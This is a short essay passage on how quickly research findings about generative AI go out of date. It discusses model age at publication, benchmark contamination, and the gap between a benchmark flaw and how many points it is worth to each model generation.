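Papers can be out of date before they appear. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) describes one that was published only three days after acceptance, yet its newest model was already about 287 days old. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon of the leading models grows about sixfold in that time. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) describes an April 2026 paper that found students outperformed generative AI on some exam questions but had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

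An experiment on a 2023 model is therefore weak evidence for discounting the scores of a 2026 model. It may matter more for the older scores at the start of the trend. If older models depended more on shortcuts than newer ones do, their scores were more inflated, and the measured trend is shallower than the true one.

The expired findings don't prove that models have become more capable in general, though. Queen and Zou reused the original tests, which had been public for months or years, and developers had good reason to fix well-known failures. A model may count the letters in "strawberry" correctly because it learned to count letters or because it trained on that question. New versions of the same tests would help distinguish these explanations.

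Flaws in a benchmark last longer than flaws in a model. If a classifier can pick the right options on a multiple-choice test without seeing the questions, it will still be able to in five years, unless someone rewrites the options. But the number of points a model gains from the flaw changes with each generation of models. A forecaster can cite an old study to show that a benchmark is exploitable, but needs a recent measurement to decide how many points to subtract.
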